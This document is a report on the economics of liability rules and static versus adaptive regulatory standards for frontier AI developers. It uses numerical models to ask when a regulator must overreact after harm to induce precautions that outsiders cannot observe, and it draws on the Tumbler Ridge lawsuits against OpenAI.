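# Static and Adaptive Liability Standards for Frontier AI Developers: Must the Regulator Overreact to Induce Precaution?

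## Liability, standards and precaution that cannot be observed

The law gets firms to guard against harming others mainly through liability rules, which determine who pays after harm occurs, and safety standards, which require specific measures beforehand. Economists developed much of the theory from the 1970s onwards for road accidents, dangerous products and pollution, and lawyers have recently applied it to developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Either kind of rule can stay fixed or become stricter after an accident, and the choice matters most when outsiders cannot observe the care that prevents accidents.

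A group of lawsuits now before a federal court in California concerns care of this sort. On 10 February 2026 an eighteen-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). OpenAI had closed her first ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. The plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits allege that two employees who reviewed the account found the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI has said that the threat fell short of its threshold for notifying police, and in November 2026 it asked the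 judge to dismiss every suit, arguing, among other things, that it had no duty to warn. The plaintiffs' central claim is that a message to the police could have prevented the killings (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

However the court rules on that claim, a regulator would find it hard to judge a developer's precautions in advance. A developer releases a model with safeguards, a user does harm, and better safeguards might have prevented it. Before the shooting, an outsider could have learned that OpenAI monitored conversations, but would have had little way to learn how well the monitoring worked or how the company would act on a reviewer's alarm.

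A regulator can try to induce care that it cannot see in two ways. It can hold developers to a fixed list of measures and hope that they also take the precautions it cannot observe. Or it can let them know that the requirements will tighten after harm, so that a firm that has an accident faces stricter requirements as well as damages. The harder question is how far the requirements must tighten. It may be enough to tighten them only as much as the regulator's new knowledge of the danger justifies, or the threat may work only if the regulator goes further.

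### Fault, harm and required measures

Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less care than the level set by the courts, called *due care*. Shavell notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that negligence is the dominant rule and that the law reserves strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Under a *regulatory standard*, a statute or an agency requires certain measures, and a firm that skips them faces a penalty even if nobody is harmed.

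In the simplest case, strict liability and negligence lead a firm to take the same level of care. Suppose that a firm spends x on care, that the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and that an accident does harm h. The total expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. Let x* be the level of care that minimises this cost; beyond it, a further dollar of care averts less than a dollar of expected harm. Under strict liability the firm itself bears x + p(x)h, so it chooses x*. Under negligence, suppose that the court sets due care at x*. A firm that spends x* owes nothing after an accident, so it has no reason to spend more. If it spent less, it would be liable for the whole of h, so it again chooses x*.

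To apply negligence, a court must calculate x* and observe what the firm did, whereas to apply strict liability it need only observe the harm and who caused it. Shavell concludes that negligence does not regulate behaviour that is hard to include in its standard, and he gives research and development as an example. A developer facing a negligence rule therefore has good reason to take the precautions a court will examine and much less reason to take others. Strict liability gives it reason to take both kinds, provided that it can and does pay for the harm.

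*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) examines how negligence law would apply to AI developers. A jury would ordinarily ask what a reasonably prudent developer would have done. Following industry practice would not guarantee that the developer avoids liability, since a whole industry can fall short of acceptable care. Breach of a statutory requirement can count as negligence in itself, whereas compliance with official standards would only be persuasive evidence of reasonable care. Misuse by third parties complicates a claim because the law does not usually require anyone to stop other people from doing harm. There are exceptions for certain relationships, and one of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. According to McIntyre, OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is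 a licensed psychotherapist. If a court finds that the developer had no duty, it does not consider how careful the developer was.

Choi prefers negligence to strict liability for AI, and the disagreement depends on whether developers know how to prevent harm at reasonable cost. Strict liability forces a firm to use what it knows about prevention. If developers lack that knowledge, the rule only penalizes them for releasing models. Choi concedes that this may be what critics want if they think the technology is not ready for the public.

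### Static and adaptive standards

A standard is a level of observable safety measures required by a regulator, a statute or a court. A *static* standard does not change in response to harm. An *adaptive* standard tightens after harm and may relax after a period without it. An agency that revises its rules every three years still has a static standard in this sense, because harm does not trigger the revisions.

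The clearest examples come from regulation, where a rule might list the tests that a developer must run before release. The standard is static if the list stays the same after a serious incident, and adaptive if the agency adds tests after an incident and drops some after several years without one. Under negligence, the standard is due care, and some change is built into it because what a prudent developer would know changes as techniques become established. Due care is adaptive only to the extent that an accident leads courts to expect more of the next defendant than they otherwise would have.

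Strict liability sets no required level of care, so a legislature has no such requirement to tighten after harm occurs. It can still widen the class of firms covered or raise a cap on damages. Insurers may also supply a standard of care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), an analysis of insurance for frontier AI, lists among insurers' tools refusing cover and requiring clients to follow certain safety practices as a condition of cover. An insurer that tightens those conditions after a large claim imposes an adaptive standard by private contract.

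Legal theorists often use the word "standard" differently from this report. In *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014), a rule fixes the required care in advance, while a standard leaves it open until firms have taken their first steps, from which the regulator can infer their compliance costs. That regulator also adjusts its demands, but in response to firms' early choices, whereas an adaptive standard responds to harm.

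Much of the theory and evidence comes from pollution control, where "standard" means something different from what it means in liability law. An environmental standard is typically a limit on emissions or a requirement to install certain equipment, and an agency enforces it while the plant is running. A liability standard is the level of care against which a court judges a firm's conduct after somebody has suffered harm, and a firm that falls short must pay the victim. Both kinds of standard share an incentive problem, because they attach consequences to measures that an outsider can check, while the chance of harm also depends on measures that an outsider cannot check.

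### Moral hazard and the developer's hidden precaution

Economists call this problem *moral hazard*, which arises when one party's costly effort protects another party who cannot observe it. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Moral Hazard*, a reference page for regulators, explains that once the regulator has set its policy, the firm typically has an incentive to exert less effort than the regulator would like. Oil spills are a standard example, since a coastguard cannot tell from inspecting a ship's hull how well the crew was trained. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (2021) recounts an earlier result by Cohen that strict liability can still bring a potential polluter to the best level of effort, so long as the authorities can trace a spill to the firm responsible. Where they cannot, monitoring effort directly may be better, though the outcome then depends on how good the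 monitoring is.

In *Environmental regulation, asymmetric information, and moral hazard* (1999), Wainwright argues that regulators monitor proxies when some aspect of environmental quality is costly to measure, and that firms may then get around the rules by exploiting whatever is costly to measure. For example, a factory can pass every inspection of its filters and still run them carelessly at night.

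For an AI developer, the proxies include publishing a safety framework, which anyone can check, and completing the tests it promises, which an auditor can check. A California bill that Choi discusses would have required developers to state protocols for reasonable care and implement them. An outsider can verify the protocols by reading them, but can verify their implementation only in part. Even when a test has been completed, an outsider can tell little about how hard the testers tried to make the model misbehave. It is similarly hard to tell how many people review flagged accounts, how skilled they are, how willing the company is to act on their warnings, and how quickly it fixes known weaknesses. Improving any of these costs money and lowers the probability of harm. They are *hidden precaution*, the part of precaution that neither regulators nor courts can observe or verify.

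Voluntary disclosure narrows the gap somewhat. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in which spies, criminals and others tried to use its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. It states that in each case the company stopped the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The document is unusually detailed, but as Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, it gives no broader figures on the scale of the misuse that the company detects. Even a count of detected cases would omit the more important number, the cases missed, since a company that catches fifty operations may have missed five or five hundred. The cases it chooses to publish are evidence that monitoring exists and sometimes works, but they cannot establish how much effort the company puts into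 it.

Litigation can later reveal precautionary decisions that were hidden when they were made, for instance by bringing out internal messages. The allegations about the two OpenAI reviewers concern a decision that nobody outside the company could have checked in June 2025. Still, a lawsuit shows how a company handled one account, usually long afterwards and against resistance. OpenAI's lawyers, for example, are trying to prevent the release of thousands of the shooter's messages to ChatGPT. How the same reviewers handled other flagged accounts would be a better measure of precaution, but that information is much harder to obtain.

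### Liability compared with regulation

The standard comparison of liability and regulation comes from two 1983 papers. In one of them, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell argues that the choice depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Liability is favoured when the firm knows more, because it leaves the decision about care to the firm. Regulation is favoured when the firm could not pay or might escape suit, because a firm that expects to pay for only part of the harm will take too little care, while a required measure binds it regardless of its assets.

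His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), formalizes the trade-off. Each firm knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across firms and must set one standard for all. The best single standard is the level of care that suits a firm of average danger, so safer firms take too much care and more dangerous firms too little. Under liability, each firm weighs its own risk, but some damages go uncollected. Regulation is better if that shortfall is severe or if firms are much alike.

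In intermediate cases, using both is best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the prospect of damages pushes the more dangerous firms above the minimum anyway. Once that prospect is too weak to push any firm above the minimum, liability contributes nothing, and the regulator has to set the standard as high as it would without liability.

The four considerations do not all favor the same approach to frontier AI. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, but Choi observes that the developers are few and their methods relatively similar, which makes a uniform standard less costly than it would be for chemical plants. The worst feared harms could exceed any company's assets, and when someone else misuses a model, the victim may never manage to hold its developer liable.

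Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion but start from firms' uncertainty about how much care a court will demand. If that uncertainty is great, as they thought likely for new technologies such as genetic engineering, negligence liability leads firms to take too little care. A minimum safety standard can correct this, and the right minimum is below the socially best level of care because liability induces further care. If the uncertainty is slight, firms tend to take more care than is socially best, to avoid being found negligent, and the same minimum makes the outcome worse.

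This analysis assumes that the regulator can observe and enforce the care it prescribes. Without that assumption, the division of labour between liability and regulation breaks down. Strict liability could still induce hidden precaution, because the court needs to observe only the harm, but its effect is limited by how much the firm expects to pay. Regulation does not depend on the firm's wealth, but it covers only what an inspector can verify. Neither can therefore induce hidden precaution against harms that are too large or too hard to trace for damages to cover. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) studies a related problem, in which a firm decides how thoroughly to investigate a product before launch. In its model, a regulator free to impose unlimited penalties could achieve the best outcome by making the firm bear the full damage, and problems arise when liability is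 capped.

An adaptive standard could fill that gap. The regulator tightens observable requirements after harm occurs, so a firm that wants to avoid stricter requirements has a reason to prevent harm by every means it has, including precautions the regulator cannot observe.

### Overreaction

Some tightening after an accident is justified even without considering incentives. If a model contributes to a disaster, the regulator learns that such models are probably more dangerous than it believed, and a more dangerous technology calls for stricter measures. A long period without harm is evidence that they are less dangerous. *Evidence-based tightening* is the change in the standard justified only by what the harm reveals about the danger. It makes the standard stricter after harm than after no harm, even if the regulator has no wish to punish or deter anybody.

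*Overreaction* is a gap wider than that one. Write e for the standard that the evidence supports and s for the standard that the regulator sets. The regulator overreacts if

s(harm) − s(no harm) > e(harm) − e(no harm).

Suppose that after a case like Tumbler Ridge, an agency required developers to report flagged users to the police at a lower threshold of suspicion. If the case showed that flagged conversations are followed by violence more often than anyone had thought, the evidence might support a lower threshold, however drastic it looked. Lowering the threshold even further, to make developers dread the next incident and watch their systems more closely, would be overreaction. Police would receive more false alarms and users would lose more privacy than the danger justified.

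A regulator overreacts when it adjusts its standard by more than the evidence supports. This does not require panic, since a calm agency can announce years ahead that it will tighten too much, and a frightened legislature may happen to tighten by the right amount. Nor does it require a very strict standard after harm. Relaxing the standard too much after a year without harm also widens the gap between the two standards, and gives the firm just as much to lose.

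## What a fixed standard can induce

A fixed rule can sometimes induce hidden precaution on its own, and then the regulator has no need to consider overreacting. A numerical example shows when this happens.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that somebody might use to cause harm of 100 (all amounts are in millions of dollars). If the developer takes only the measures that outsiders can check, the probability of harm is 0.3. For 4, it can also fix known weaknesses quickly and hire experienced people to review flagged accounts, which lowers the probability to 0.1. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has done so. This hidden precaution prevents expected harm of (0.3 − 0.1) × 100 = 20, so society gains 20 − 4 = 16.

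### Strict liability and the firm that cannot pay

Under strict liability, the developer weighs the cost of precaution against the damages it expects to avoid. Let D be its *collectible damages*, meaning what it would in fact pay after harm, given its assets, any legal cap and the chance that a court holds it liable. Without the precaution it expects to pay 0.3D. With the precaution it spends 4 and expects to pay 0.1D. It therefore takes the precaution if

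0.2D ≥ 4, which means D ≥ 20.

More generally, a firm takes a precaution that costs c and lowers the probability of harm by Δ if ΔD ≥ c.

| Collectible damages | Expected cost without precaution | Expected cost with precaution | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 | No |
| 16 | 4.8 | 5.6 | No |
| 20 | 6 | 6 | Just |
| 30 | 9 | 7 | Yes |
| 100 | 30 | 14 | Yes |

If only 10 can be collected from the developer, the precaution would save it 2 in expected damages and cost it 4, so the developer does not take it. This is the *judgment-proof problem*, in which a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000, who will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. In his model, people with very few assets take no care under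 strict liability, and above that level care increases with assets.

A judgment-proof firm may still take precautions. A developer that could pay only 20 of the 100 would still take this one, because it prevents harm worth five times its cost. If the same reduction in risk cost 16, it would still be worthwhile, but the developer would take it only if it could pay at least 80. Limited liability most discourages expensive precautions whose benefits only modestly exceed their costs.

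It also affects whether the developer releases the model at all. With 10 collectible and no precaution, the developer expects to pay 3, so it will release a model that earns it slightly more than 3, even though the expected harm is 30. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. He adds that safety regulation does not solve this problem, since a firm that obeys the rules still does not pay for the harm that remains.

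### Why collectible damages fall short

A firm's assets are only one limit on what it pays for harm. *Standards and Incentives in Safety Regulation* (Reinshagen, 2010) points to legal caps, such as the $75 million US cap on economic and natural-resource damages from an offshore oil spill, which excludes direct clean-up costs. Courts may also exclude or underestimate some kinds of loss, such as pain and suffering. Victims may never win a case because they cannot identify who harmed them or prove that the firm's conduct caused the harm. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) treats injurers who never reach court as a separate problem, the "disappearing defendant".

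Limited assets and a low chance of being found liable weaken a developer's incentives in the same way, at least if it cares only about its average costs. A company with assets of 10 that is certain to be found liable has collectible damages of 10, and so does a company that could pay the full 100 but has a one-in-ten chance of losing in court. The two problems also compound each other. A developer with assets of 40 has twice what is needed to make it careful when liability is certain, but if victims have only a one-in-four chance of winning, its collectible damages are 10, half of what is needed.

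How serious the problem is for frontier AI depends on the size of the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* asks whether developers could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly what insurers could feasibly cover. Based on mid-2025 finances, it judges that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while many of the start-ups plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors, if the investors were not scared off. Those finances have dated quickly. Lawfare uses a larger benchmark, Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and argues that no AI firm could be expected to cover a catastrophe of that size alone.

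In the insurance analysis, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also doubts that inability to pay is the industry's main distortion, having argued the opposite in earlier work. Trout now objects that the standard model counts only a firm's present assets and ignores the future profits it would lose in bankruptcy. The objection has force, because a developer that would lose 10 in business on top of damages of 10 would have 20 at stake and would just be willing to take the precaution. But the argument depends on people blaming the firm for the accident, so it does little for harms that nobody can trace to a developer. For the richest companies, that difficulty in tracing harm probably limits liability more than inability to pay does.

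### A fixed regulatory standard

Suppose a regulator requires certain tests before release, and the tests cost the developer K. The developer with 10 collectible then expects to pay K + 3 without the hidden precaution and K + 5 with it. The difference is still 2, however large K is, because the developer pays K whether or not harm occurs. Raising the standard may make the model safer, but it does not change the developer's decision about the hidden precaution. To change that decision, the cost of compliance would have to depend on whether harm occurred, as it does under an adaptive standard.

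Regulators of older technologies know well that a rule can hardly prescribe what nobody can measure, such as "safety culture". Reinshagen notes that experts stressed failings in safety culture when they analysed the Chernobyl accident and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

The calculation assumes that the required tests do not change how much the hidden precaution achieves. If they do, a fixed standard can increase or reduce hidden precaution. Suppose we vary the example so that the tests catch many of the dangers good reviewers would have caught. The probability of harm without the hidden precaution falls from 0.3 to 0.2, but with it the probability remains 0.1. A developer with 30 collectible, which used to take the precaution, would now spend 4 to reduce its expected liability by only 3. It therefore stops, and the stricter standard raises the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.2.

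Tests could instead make the precaution more effective by showing reviewers where to look. A developer with 16 collectible would take the precaution once it reduced the probability of harm by 0.25. No test could induce the developer with 10 collectible to take it this way, because even eliminating the whole risk of 0.3 would save that developer only 3.

Reinshagen works out how strict the standard should be when such interactions exist. If required measures displace hidden care and liability is weak enough, the best standard is stricter than it would be if the regulator could observe everything. Firms are then taking little hidden care anyway, so there is little to displace, and the required measures must provide more of the precaution. If the two kinds of care reinforce each other, the best standard is laxer, because required measures achieve less when firms neglect the hidden care that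 would make them effective. Combining regulation with liability still makes sense in this setting. *The joint use of regulation and strict liability with multidimensional care* (Bhole and Wagner, 2008) finds that the combination can help even when firms could pay in full, if a firm that does harm might escape conviction.

### A fixed standard of due care

Negligence gives a firm a stronger incentive than strict liability to take care that a court can verify. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a defendant is negligent if the burden of an omitted precaution is less than the expected loss it would have prevented. Here the burden is 4 and the prevented loss is 20, so a court that knew the facts would find a developer negligent for omitting the precaution. A developer that took it would escape liability altogether, saving 0.3D instead of the 0.2D it would save under strict liability. It would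 therefore take the precaution once D reached about 13.3, rather than the 20 needed under strict liability. Shavell proves more generally that people begin to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability.

That advantage disappears when the court cannot verify the precaution. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer's failure to test rigorously for jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, would be strong evidence of negligence. A court can find out whether the developer ran such tests, but not how good its reviewers were. Precaution that the court cannot verify therefore saves the developer nothing, and the developer will not spend 4 on it even if it could pay all 100.

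Some of what is hidden today could become verifiable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that AI labs' lack of transparency makes it hard to check safety claims and assign liability, and proposes fuller safety documentation. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the relevant choices are hidden inside a few companies.

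In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence but would change what victims must prove. If a model behaved much as a human wrongdoer would, or was plainly less safe than people could legitimately expect, a jury could hear the case without further evidence of carelessness. A developer could no longer rely on its verifiable measures to keep such cases out of court, so it would again have a reason to take hidden precautions.

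### Penalties that depend on evidence

A fixed rule need not impose the same penalty on every firm that does harm. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, by Poggi and Strulovici, models a firm that investigates its product before launch. Evidence about the danger arrives gradually and is never conclusive, and each further day of investigation costs money. The regulator can penalize the firm only if the product does damage, and the maximum penalty is less than the damage.

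If the regulator always imposes that maximum, the firm launches on weaker evidence of safety than is socially best. This holds even when society gains more from the launch than the firm does, provided that the ratio of the harm to society's gain exceeds the ratio of the maximum penalty to the firm's profit. A better schedule keeps the maximum for firms that launched on weak evidence and lowers the penalty for those that had gathered stronger evidence of safety. Although the regulator cannot raise the penalty above the maximum, the prospect of a lower one gives the firm a reason to keep investigating.

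The same idea works in the running example if the developer's precaution leaves evidence that a court can examine after harm. If the court can collect at most 16 from the developer and imposes a flat penalty of 16, the developer expects to pay 4.8 without the precaution and 5.6 with it, so it does not take the precaution. If the court cuts the penalty to 6 for a developer that can show the evidence, the expected cost with the precaution falls to 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.6, which is less than 4.8, so the developer takes it. If the court can collect only 10, even waiving the penalty would fail, because the precaution costs 4 and the developer expects to pay only 3 without it. The regulator would have to pay the careful developer 10 after an accident to make the precaution worthwhile. Poggi and Strulovici's model allows such payments, but it is hard to imagine a legislature rewarding a company whose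 product has just done harm.

The method depends on evidence surviving until the accident. Evidence sometimes survives for a very long time. The paper opens with a 2019 judgment that made the paint manufacturer Sherwin-Williams pay hundreds of millions of dollars over lead paint, on the ground that paint makers knew or should have known of its dangers decades earlier. But firms can anticipate how their records will look in court. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability may discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee finds that a seller who is strictly liable for harm that nobody could have foreseen may test too much in secret, so that it can withdraw or repair a harmful product before the public notices, or test too little, for fear that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result. A discount for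 evidence would counter the temptation to test too little only if an unfavourable finding, honestly recorded and acted on, did not count against the firm.

### Predictability and protection from suit

Fixed rules have advantages that the calculations so far leave out. A company can plan years ahead for a requirement it knows will stay the same. It may still conceal an incident to avoid paying damages, but it has no reason to conceal one to keep the next version of the rule lenient.

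A fixed standard can also reduce the risk of litigation. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) assumes that courts make mistakes and that firms capture only part of the social benefit of their activity. In its model, a court can see perfectly whether a firm took a precaution but may misjudge whether the firm needed it. A firm with a safe design might therefore have to pay damages for omitting a precaution it didn't need, and fear of this may keep it out of the market even though society would gain from its entry. A regulator can help by assessing designs in advance and limiting the damages that firms with apparently safe designs could face. Regulation alone outperforms litigation alone only if the regulator judges more accurately than the courts.

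In this theory, compliance should block lawsuits entirely only if the activity would be worth having even from a firm that neglected a precaution it needed to take. In the running example, a developer that omits the precaution causes expected harm of 30. If releasing the model brings society benefits of at least 30, compliance should give complete protection. If the benefits are between 14 (the combined cost of precaution and remaining harm) and 30, compliance should only reduce the damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that vaccines might qualify for complete protection and that aircraft maintenance would not, and they expect qualifying cases to be rare.

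The argument for protection from suit assumes that courts can verify precaution, and it sets aside the judgment-proof problem. Protection does more harm when courts can't observe the precaution. Under strict liability, a developer with 30 in collectible assets takes the precaution. If complying with a list of observable measures protects it from suit, the developer saves 4 by dropping the precaution, and society loses 16. That loss might be worth accepting if the protection brought enough valuable models to market. Liability doesn't induce a developer with 10 in collectible assets to take any precaution, so protecting it from suit would not change its level of precaution, but victims would lose the little they could have collected.

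## How an adaptive standard creates incentives, and when it must overreact

In the basic example, a fixed standard doesn't affect hidden precaution because the developer pays the same compliance cost, K, whether or not its model does harm. Under an adaptive standard, it pays K(harm) if harm has occurred and a smaller amount, K(no harm), otherwise. The difference is the *compliance gap*, G. A developer that avoids harm saves G as well as the damages.

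### From compliance cost to incentive

The example now has two periods. In the first, the regulator announces both standards, the developer decides whether to spend 4 on better reviewers and quicker fixes, and harm either occurs or does not. In the second, the developer pays its collectible damages, D, if there was harm, and meets the standard announced for that outcome. Its expected costs are:

without the precaution: 0.3 × (D + K(harm)) + 0.7 × K(no harm)

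with the precaution: 4 + 0.1 × (D + K(harm)) + 0.9 × K(no harm)

Subtracting one from the other, the developer takes the precaution if

0.2 × (D + G) ≥ 4, which means D + G ≥ 20.

A developer takes a precaution that costs c and lowers the probability of harm by Δ if Δ(D + G) ≥ c, where D is the damages and G is the compliance gap. This is the condition for strict liability with the gap added to the damages. A developer from whom 10 can be collected therefore takes the precaution only if the gap is at least 10.

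A dollar of compliance gap gives the developer the same incentive as a dollar of damages, but a legal cap on damages does not limit it, and no victim has to win a lawsuit. The regulator still has to connect the harm to the developer. If it did so only half the time, the gap would have to be 20 instead of 10.

Insurance makes the gap even more important. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* notes that insurance weakens the incentive to take care, and that more cover weakens it further. Suppose an insurer agreed to pay 7 of the developer's 10 in damages, for a premium that did not depend on the hidden precaution. The developer would then have to pay only 3 in damages itself, so the gap would have to be 17.

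### How much of the gap the evidence supplies

Part of the gap is no loss to society, because harm is a reason to tighten the standard anyway. Guerra and Hlobil (2015), in *Tailoring Negligence Standards to Accident Records*, model this kind of tightening on its own. In their model, some people are more accident-prone than others, but no one, including the authorities, knows who is. After one period, everyone can see who has had an accident. Those people are more likely to be accident-prone, so the best standard of due care rises for them and falls for everyone else.

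The two changes are usually unequal. If half the people have a 15% chance of an accident and the other half a 5% chance, an accident raises the probability that a person belongs to the dangerous half from 50% to 75%, whereas a period without one lowers it only to about 47%. Accidents are rare in this case, so each one is highly informative, while an uneventful period is likely for either group.

The standard in Guerra and Hlobil's model applies directly to the care people take, so the authorities do not need to react more strongly than the evidence warrants. The first period is the one complication, because a laxer standard then produces more accidents and so more information about who is dangerous. The best initial standard may be higher or lower than it would be if nobody kept records.

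Suppose the evidence supports a standard that costs the developer 7 to meet after harm and 3 after no harm. Tightening the standard based on evidence then creates a gap of 4. Adding the 10 that can be collected from the developer puts 14 at stake. The precaution saves the developer 0.2 × 14 = 2.8 but costs 4, so the developer does not take it. The precaution breaks even only when 20 is at stake, so a regulator with no other tool must add the missing 6 by overreacting.

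### The cheapest way to add the missing 6

If a standard is stricter than the evidence supports, developers spend more on safety than the safety is worth, or keep useful models off the market. If it is too lax, they leave out measures that would have been worth their cost. Let the social loss from a deviation of d be (γ/2)d², where d is the change in the developer's compliance cost and γ determines how large the loss is for a given deviation. Because the deviation is squared, small deviations cause very little loss and large ones cause disproportionately more. This is a reasonable approximation because, at the standard the evidence supports, the last dollar of safety spending buys about a dollar's worth of safety.

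The regulator can raise the standard after harm by u and lower the standard after no harm by v, as long as u + v = 6. Since the developer will now take the precaution, harm occurs with probability 0.1. The expected distortion cost is therefore

(γ/2) × (0.1u² + 0.9v²).

The expected distortion cost is lowest when 0.1u = 0.9v, so u should be nine times v. The regulator adds 5.4 to the standard after harm and subtracts 0.6 after no harm. The two standards then cost the developer 12.4 and 2.4, a gap of 10, and the expected distortion cost is 1.62γ.

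Other ways of dividing the 6 create a larger expected loss for society. Adding all of it to the standard after harm would create a loss of 1.8γ, dividing it equally would create a loss of 4.5γ, and taking all of it off the standard after no harm would create a loss of 16.2γ (if a standard could fall that far). The developer responds only to the difference between the two standards, so each of these gives it the same incentive. But society bears the distortion after harm only one time in ten and the distortion after no harm nine times in ten. If p is the probability of harm when the developer is careful, the overreaction with the smallest expected loss puts a share of 1 − p on the standard after harm, and this share grows as harm becomes rarer.

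Overreacting in this way widens the gap between the two outcomes without making the standard stricter on average. A careful developer expects to spend 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.4 on compliance under evidence-based tightening, and 0.1 × 12.4 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 3.4 under overreaction.

If the precaution costs the same, overreaction is a more expensive way to prevent larger, rarer harms, even though the regulator would hardly ever have to carry it out. Suppose the harm is ten times as large and a tenth as likely, so that it is 1,000 and the precaution lowers its probability from 0.03 to 0.01. The precaution still prevents expected harm of 20 at a cost of 4. But because it lowers the probability by only 0.02, the developer will take the precaution only if it has 200 at stake. With 10 collectible and an evidence-based gap of 4, the missing amount is 186. The standard after harm would have to cost the developer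 about 191, and the expected distortion cost would be about 171γ, more than a hundred times what it was before.

### When overreaction is worth its cost

The table compares three policies for the developer from which at most 10 can be collected. Losses are relative to an ideal outcome in which the developer takes the precaution and both standards match the evidence.

| Policy | Standard after harm | Standard after no harm | Precaution taken? | Expected social loss |
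|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best static standard | 4.2 | 4.2 | No | 16 + 1.68γ |
| Evidence-based tightening | 7 | 3 | No | 16 |
| Overreaction | 12.4 | 2.4 | Yes | 1.62γ |

The 16 is the net benefit that society loses when the developer omits the precaution. Society also loses it under the best static standard, which in addition does not adjust to what the first period revealed. That standard is 4.2, an average of the right level after harm (7) and the right level after no harm (3), weighted by the 0.3 probability of harm when the developer is careless. It is therefore too lax by 2.8 after harm and too strict by 1.2 after no harm.

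Overreaction is better than the static standard whatever the value of γ. It is better than evidence-based tightening if 1.62γ is less than 16, that is, if γ is below about 9.9. This limit is generous, because with γ at 9.9, adding the extra 5.4 to the standard after harm would cause society a loss of about 144 each time, more than the harm of 100 that triggered it. Accepting that loss in advance can still make sense, because the regulator would impose the extra 5.4 only one time in ten, and the threat of it lowers the probability of harm from 0.3 to 0.1.

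How much the regulator has to overreact depends heavily on how much liability already contributes.

| Collectible damages | Gap needed | Standards after harm and after no harm | Distortion cost | Worthwhile if γ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 21.4 and 1.4 | 11.52γ | 1.4 |
| 5 | 15 | 16.9 and 1.9 | 5.45γ | 2.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.4 and 2.4 | 1.62γ | 9.9 |
| 15 | 5 | 7.9 and 2.9 | 0.045γ | 356 |
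| 16 | 4 | 7 and 3 | 0 | Any value |

Once collectible damages reach 16, evidence-based tightening is enough and the regulator need not overreact. Below that, the loss from distortion rises with the square of the shortfall. Raising collectible damages from 10 to 15, for instance by requiring developers to hold more capital, would remove 97% of that loss. Overreaction therefore works best as a supplement to liability that is almost sufficient, and it is least attractive for developers from whom the least can be collected.

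These results depend partly on the precaution being all or nothing. A gap of 9 would distort both standards, and the developer would still not take the precaution. In reality, a company can choose how much precaution to take, for example by hiring three more reviewers instead of thirty. Widening the gap slightly beyond what the evidence justifies then induces slightly more precaution, and the first small distortion does almost no harm. The regulator should therefore overreact at least a little whenever the developer has less at stake than society does. How much it should overreact depends on γ and on how strongly the developer responds.

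### What the word "must" depends on

The regulator has to overreact only if three conditions hold. The precaution must be hidden, since otherwise the regulator could require it. Collectible damages must be too low to induce it, and the evidence-based gap between the standards must be too small to make up the difference. If an accident revealed enough danger to justify standards costing 13 and 3, the developer would take the precaution without any overreaction, even if the new rule seemed harsh to the industry.

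The developer must also believe that the regulator will do what it has announced. By the time harm occurs, the developer has already decided how much precaution to take, so imposing a standard of 12.4 when the evidence supports 7 is wasteful. A regulator that cared only about the future would be tempted to go back to 7, and a developer that expected this would ignore the threat. Not every regulatory threat creates this temptation. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that a government can sometimes encourage cleaner technology with a credible threat that makes stricter rules likely but not certain. But that policy is meant to encourage innovation, while here the regulator must impose a standard that it knows is too strict.

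The threat of a stricter standard also works only if the developer has enough future business to lose, because it can shut down instead of complying. If its second-period business is worth less than 12.4 before compliance costs, it will close after harm, and the overreaction will cost it less than the intended 10. Damages and stricter standards may therefore both fail to deter a start-up with few assets and poor prospects. The threat is more effective against a profitable company that would pay little in damages because victims would struggle to prove their case.

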